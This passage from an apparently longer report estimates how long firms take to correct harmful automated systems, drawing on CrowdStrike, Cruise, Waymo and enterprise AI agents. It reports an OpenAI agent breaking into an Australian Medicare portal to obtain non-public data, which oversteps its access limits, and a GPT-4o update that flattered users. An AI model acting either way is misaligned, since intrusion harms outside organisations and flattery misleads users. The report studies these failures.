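CrowdStrike still corrected the fault quickly. Within weeks, without being ordered to, it had added checks, begun sending updates to a few customers before the rest, and let customers delay them. The outage was visible all over the world, customers were renewing their contracts, and releasing updates in stages is cheap, so bearing even a small share of the loss was enough to make the company act. Software companies had been releasing updates in stages for years, but CrowdStrike had not done so for this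 kind of file before the outage, when it could have expected others to bear most of the losses from any failure.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an organisation that had no dealings with the company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

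| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | It confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
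| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It deserves some credit for finding it, since the agent had cost it nothing and Services Australia apparently knew nothing about the breach until OpenAI emailed. But OpenAI then took four more weeks to tell the agency, and it sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. A company would surely have acted faster if it had lost its own data.

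The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent read patient-level records or personal information, although *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files. A weakness in the portal was also part of the cause, and OpenAI's disclosure gave the agency a chance to fix it before a criminal found it.

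The pressure to change has come from the Australian government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If that law requires prompt disclosure, it would shorten delays like the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not delays like the 54 days before that unless it also requires companies to monitor their agents.

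### How Cruise lost its licence

Driverless cars are a better test of whether private firms can be made to bear such costs, because two competitors operated under the same rules. On 30 September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted both Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge the public for autonomous services (California DMV, 2021). Commercial passenger rides also needed approval from a second state agency.

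On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise played a video of the crash to officials but did not plainly tell them about the dragging. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate criticised Cruise's leaders for an adversarial attitude to regulators.

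Cruise's fines came to a little over $2 million. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. Market selection therefore ended Cruise's robotaxi business, but the suspension had kept its driverless cars off the road for more than a year while Waymo expanded. Without the suspension, a single injury that Cruise could settle out of court would hardly have changed its plans, given GM's funding.

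### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has by far the best evidence that an automated system can harm other people less than the humans it replaces. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. At that benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo had about 182, which is 82% fewer. It also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

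Waymo chose the method behind these figures, but outsiders have found something similar. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. The study removed duplicates from companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human one.

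Insurance claims measure the external cost more directly, because they record the losses for which other people sought compensation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, so modern brakes and sensors explain little of the difference.

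Waymo faces almost none of the obstacles that blocked correction in the other cases. A crash happens at a known time and place, the car's sensors record it, and federal rules require companies to report it. No employee or customer was driving, so Waymo cannot blame one, and its parent company can pay any likely award. Most importantly, the state can revoke Waymo's permit, as Waymo saw happen to Cruise. These pressures may not have made Waymo careful, since its engineers were cautious before the pressures were strong. But they have made carelessness expensive, and Waymo has still built what looks like a profitable business with cars that injure far fewer people.

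Nobody can tell whether Waymo's rivals do as well, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate from them. Requiring companies to publish their mileage would cost them almost nothing and would let regulators and customers compare their crash rates.

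### Waymo's recalls and freeway pauses

Waymo has been less successful with dangerous mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 it recalled its software because cars were passing stopped school buses, and said it had repaired the whole fleet by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that federal officials opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the company had no injury claims to learn from.

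Waymo's trouble with roadworks followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that in the spring of 2026 robotaxis drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

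The DMV disagreed and barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the Route 101 incident. The problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and the repairs that followed the incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 19 November the company filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had finished repairing on 6 November, after a collision. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo still had no remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

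Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, as Waymo stressed, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, about 15 intrusions without a collision cannot rule out a rate of one collision per five intrusions. The people at risk are road workers, who gain nothing from the service. The regulator acted on near misses, which do not otherwise affect a firm's profits, and so imposed a loss on the firm.

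The ban also gives Waymo a better incentive to fix its cars than a fine would. A company pays a fine once, and Citigroup was still working on its repairs after its fines. Waymo loses its California freeway business every day until it shows that its cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles. California has also added smaller penalties. Under rules announced in April 2026, police can cite driverless cars, and officials can order a fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes. A company whose cars stay there risks its permit, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

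An imposed correction can also be a mistake. Some passengers who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will travel the same route with a human driver, and if Waymo's safety advantage on city streets carries over to freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, so its record so far is not enough to tell whether the ban does this.

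## An estimate of correction lags for AI agents

Organisations have taken from 14 minutes (Citigroup's mistaken order) to about 16 years (the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions) to stop a harmful automated process. The time firms take to correct AI agents will therefore depend mainly on which earlier failures the agents' mistakes resemble.

The table divides the lag into its four parts as far as the evidence allows. Figures marked "from launch" also include the earlier parts.

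| Field | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution | Source | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading errors | Up to 14 minutes | Up to 45 minutes | Minutes | Minutes | Knight, Citigroup | The clock starts at the first loss, which leaves out Knight's seven years with a hidden defect |
| Software rollouts | Days to months | 10 weeks to 14 months from launch | Not separately known | 7 months to 2 years | Hershey, Nike, National Grid | Rich companies with visible failures |
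| Offshoring | Not separately known | 2 to 4 years from launch | Sometimes waits for a new manager | Not separately known | German case studies | Only firms that admitted failure |
| AI layoffs | Not separately known | Not separately known | 3 weeks to 15 months from launch or announcement | Days if staff are still there, otherwise probably months | Commonwealth Bank, Klarna, rehiring data | AI is too new for long lags to have ended |
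| Harm to outsiders | 78 minutes to 54 days, where known | Hours to 20 years | 3 weeks to 4 months once outsiders apply pressure | Days to weeks, but over 10 years for compensation | CrowdStrike, OpenAI, Cruise, Michigan, Horizon | Famous scandals, the slowest of them at public bodies |

Most of these biases make the lags look too short, because firms that have not yet noticed or admitted a failure are missing from the data. The lag in the last row may instead look too long, since a scandal that lasts twenty years attracts more attention than one that ends in a month. The offshoring row does not use the twelve-year stays estimated earlier, because many of those firms were right to stay abroad.

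### Ranges for three kinds of agent failure

If an agent deletes a database or makes a run of wrong payments, the failure is visible and the firm bears the loss. An agent that slowly drives customers away also costs the firm money, but managers can blame the loss on many other things. An agent that wrongly rejects job applicants costs the firm little, because the applicants bear most of the loss.

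| Part of the lag | Visible, paid for by the firm | Gradual, hard to attribute | Borne by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 day to 1 month | 3 to 12 months | 1 week to 1 year |
| Attribution | 1 day to 2 months | 2 to 18 months | 2 weeks to 3 years |
| Decision | 1 day to 1 month | 1 to 6 months | 2 weeks to 5 years |
| Execution | 1 day to 6 months | 1 to 6 months | 1 week to 1 year |
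| **Whole lag** | **4 days to 10 months** | **7 months to 3½ years** | **6 weeks to 10 years, or never** |

These ranges are judgements, not measurements, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The clock starts when the firm launches the faulty agent and stops when the harmful practice ends. Compensation and general learning come later.
- The firm does eventually correct the failure. Only "or never" in the last column allows for failures that nobody corrects.
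- The fault appears soon after launch and recurs often.
- At the short end, the firm can repair the agent or still has staff who can take over. At the long end, it has to hire and train people.
- A firm that is slow at one part is slow at the others, so the whole lag is a simple sum.
- Managers need about as long to accept blame and choose a remedy as they did with older technology.

For visible failures, the estimated lag ranges from about Replit's few days to about Hershey's 42 weeks. The upper estimate for gradual failures allows 30 months for detection and attribution, which is within the two to four years that German manufacturers needed to recognise that moving production abroad had been a mistake. The lower half of that span seems more likely for agents, because a firm can check an agent's past decisions more easily than it can investigate a foreign factory. A reasonable single guess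 is two months for visible failures and eighteen months for gradual ones.

No single estimate would be useful for failures that hurt outsiders. Cruise lost its permits in 22 days, faster than the range, and Horizon took longer. The lag depends a lot on whether a regulator can stop the firm directly or the victims have to go to court.

Surveys do not yet narrow this estimate. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. *AI Rollback* (2026) reports research by CambrianEdge.ai in which only 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. As with the rehiring rates, both figures could be right, since a company with seven agents, each with an independent 18% chance of withdrawal, has a 75% chance of having withdrawn at least one. But neither percentage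 shows how long the faulty agents had been running.

### What could make correction faster

A supplier can repair a model once for all its customers, which carmakers and ERP suppliers never could. On 25 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Free users had the earlier version back by 29 April (The Decoder, 2025) without having to do anything.

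However, ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in their own conversations. A fault in an agent that works unseen in an accounts department would take longer to find. Fast feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, which did not reflect how satisfied they would be over time.

Central changes can also make a working product worse. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that paying users of Claude complained after Anthropic tightened usage limits. Several weeks earlier, the head of Anthropic's coding tool had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. An agent that depended on the old setting could develop a new fault even if the firm using it had changed nothing.

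Detailed logs should speed up attribution, though perhaps by less than one might hope. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had unusually good records on 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3.

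The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using as a control colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They attributed an increase of only about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time and might or might not have been due to AI. The logs did not record which model a developer was using, so the researchers could not tell when anyone had switched to a better one. An ordinary firm with worse records will find it hard to explain a 5% fall in customer satisfaction. To do so, it would at least need to log the model and instructions used for each decision.

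Contracts that are easy to cancel help less than logs do, because often something other than the contract keeps a firm from going back to manual work. The company in the study switched from one coding tool, Cursor, to another, Claude Code, and dropped Cursor in February 2026. But by the end of the study about 90% of its pull requests were labelled "AI-created", so returning to writing most code by hand would be a much larger job than changing suppliers.

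Fast tests are probably the most useful of these features, especially when the supplier changes the model. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports that technology executives advise retesting after such changes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) in effect recommends applying the rule of three before a firm stops reviewing a kind of task. If the acceptable error rate is 1 in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 audits without an error.

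A firm that audits 400 live decisions a month would need seven and a half months to reach 3,000. But Anthropic released new models in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and a firm that adopted each one and restarted its count would never finish at that pace. It could instead keep 3,000 old cases with known answers and run every new model on them overnight. That would expose the kinds of error that had occurred in those cases, but not new kinds.

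### What reverts miss

The software company seems to have doubled its output without making mistakes at a higher rate. The share of its pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If AI had filled the product with obvious faults, developers would have been undoing a larger share of their work.

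But developers revert only the faults they notice, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

Suppose 4 of every 100 changes used to be faulty and developers noticed and reverted 2 of them. After output doubles, 12 of every 200 are faulty and developers revert 4. Developers revert 2% of changes both times, but unnoticed faults have risen from 2 to 8. These numbers are invented, but a similar pattern would be consistent with the company's data.

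Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of a revert. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but that window would miss a fault that takes six months to appear. Reverts also provide little information about outages or about whether the code will be hard to maintain, so they are a poor check on gradual failures, though a reasonable one on visible failures.

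An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* suggests how trust in an agent can delay detection of its errors. Reviewers were told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. They checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefings reached the client with a wrong figure. None did when reviewers knew the true rate. Reviewers caught the mistake every time they looked up the relevant line. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft, which the firm in the example would have recorded as a productivity gain, but it led to an expected 135 minutes of later damage, based on the 600 minutes per error set in the instructions. The stakes existed only in a prompt, so the exact figures may not carry over to offices.

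### What could make correction slower

The people who can take over from an agent are often the ones who can tell when it is wrong. He et al. cite research finding that experienced developers are best at checking AI's work, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode this skill. A firm that dismisses its experts therefore takes longer both to detect failures and to correct them, as Ford found. Even a firm that dismisses no one may find after three years that its staff can no longer do the job unaided.

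Firms may try to make up for this by having one AI system check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, slightly more than 5% get past both.

AI systems seem to resemble each other more than people do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied reviews of scientific papers from Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. This is only indirect evidence of shared blind spots, because two good reviewers might make the same criticism after both finding a real mistake.

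Shared models also make it harder for firms to learn by comparison. If ten retailers run the same model and it gets worse at handling refunds, each will look normal beside the others. But the supplier receives complaints from all ten, so it may notice the problem before any of them does. Whether shared models speed up or slow down correction probably depends on whether firms report small failures to the supplier. According to *AI Rollback*, 62% of organisations had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work, so many would have little to report.

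The assumption that a fault appears soon after launch does not hold for rare failures. A small firm could use the fraud-prone invoice agent described earlier for about two years before its first loss. The failure would then be obvious and expensive, but the lag from launch to correction would be similar to that of a gradual failure.

### Why the lag matters more when use is growing

A correction lag four times as long does about four times the damage when use is constant, and much more when use is growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates that estimate to November 2026 and puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

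If the use of a faulty model grows g-fold a year, its use after t years is gᵗ times the initial level. At 4.6-fold growth, use reaches 4.6^0.5 = 2.1 times the initial level if people find the flaw after 6 months, and 4.6² = 21 times if they find it after 24 months. The damage accumulated over t years is proportional to (gᵗ − 1)/ln g, so it is about 18 times as large after 24 months as after 6.

| What exposure follows | Growth per year | Exposure after 6 months | Exposure after 24 months | Total damage, 24 months compared with 6 |
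|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | 1× | 1× | 1× | 4× |
| Computing capacity | 2.6× | 1.6× | 6.8× | 9× |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | 2.1× | 21× | 18× |
| Text that AI models process | 10× | 3.2× | 100× | 46× |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which found that the amount of text processed by Google's models, and by all providers' models, had been growing at about that rate. Epoch AI calls its demand estimates highly uncertain. The same article put growth in capacity to run a fixed model at 3.4-fold a year, so even capacity estimates vary with the method.

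Capacity is only a rough proxy for deployment because it measures what the chips could do, not what firms use them for. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, but they warn that demand may not keep up. Epoch AI points out that some of the world's AI hardware runs other kinds of models, such as recommendation systems. Deployment can also grow faster than capacity. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the value of this use among the company's researchers, which would grow 64-fold in six months at that rate.

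A single firm's exposure may not grow at all. Once the shoe retailer's agent handles every refund, the number of wrong refunds can grow only if sales grow or more dishonest customers find the weakness. The 4.6-fold figure is more relevant to a flaw in a model that thousands of firms are adopting, but it overstates the danger if the supplier removes the flaw by replacing the model within a year. Growth this fast is also unlikely to last for many years, so applying it to the ten-year end of the range for outsiders would be meaningless.

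### When the agent improves before the firm reacts

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A firm that is slow to drop a loss-making agent may therefore find that the agent has become worth keeping.

Suppose an agent brings in 80 a month after running costs, and its failures cost 120 a month at launch. The firm loses 40 in the first month. If better models halve the cost of failures every year, the agent stops losing money after about seven months (12 × log₂ 1.5) and recovers its earlier losses by about month fifteen. A firm with the eighteen-month lag suggested above for gradual failures would withdraw the agent about three months after it had recovered those losses.

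The launch could still have been premature. Waiting seven months would have avoided a total loss of about 130, unless early use taught the firm's staff something they could not have learned otherwise, which is possible. At the software company, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with accumulated use, and the company approached its target only in the tenth month. AI users did not gain clearly more than non-users after any of the three model releases, so practice may have mattered more than better models. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, which is too few to be sure.

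A firm whose persistence pays off may have been patient or merely lucky. A patient firm can produce a forecast, written before launch, that states how much it expected to lose, what had to improve and by when, and at what point it would stop. The software company met part of this standard because it named its measure and deadline in advance. A lucky firm has no such forecast and explains its strategy only after the results improve. A firm that refuses to learn may have had a forecast, but it moves the deadline or changes the measure each time it misses.

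Rerunning stored cases can help show whether an improvement came from the model or from the firm. The retailer could run last year's refund claims through the old and new models, trying each model with both the old and new checks. If the new model does well even with the old checks, the supplier produced the improvement, and the retailer may make the same mistake with its next agent. If the old model does well with the new checks, the retailer has learned something it can use again.

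One successful agent is weak evidence of whether a firm is patient or refuses to learn. The firm's other projects provide more evidence, especially those that did not improve. A patient firm will have stopped some of them at the limits it set, while a firm that refuses to learn will still be running them all. The firm's behaviour while it waits is also evidence, because managers who expect an agent to become reliable next year have good reason to keep it on a few cases until then and little reason to dismiss the department now.
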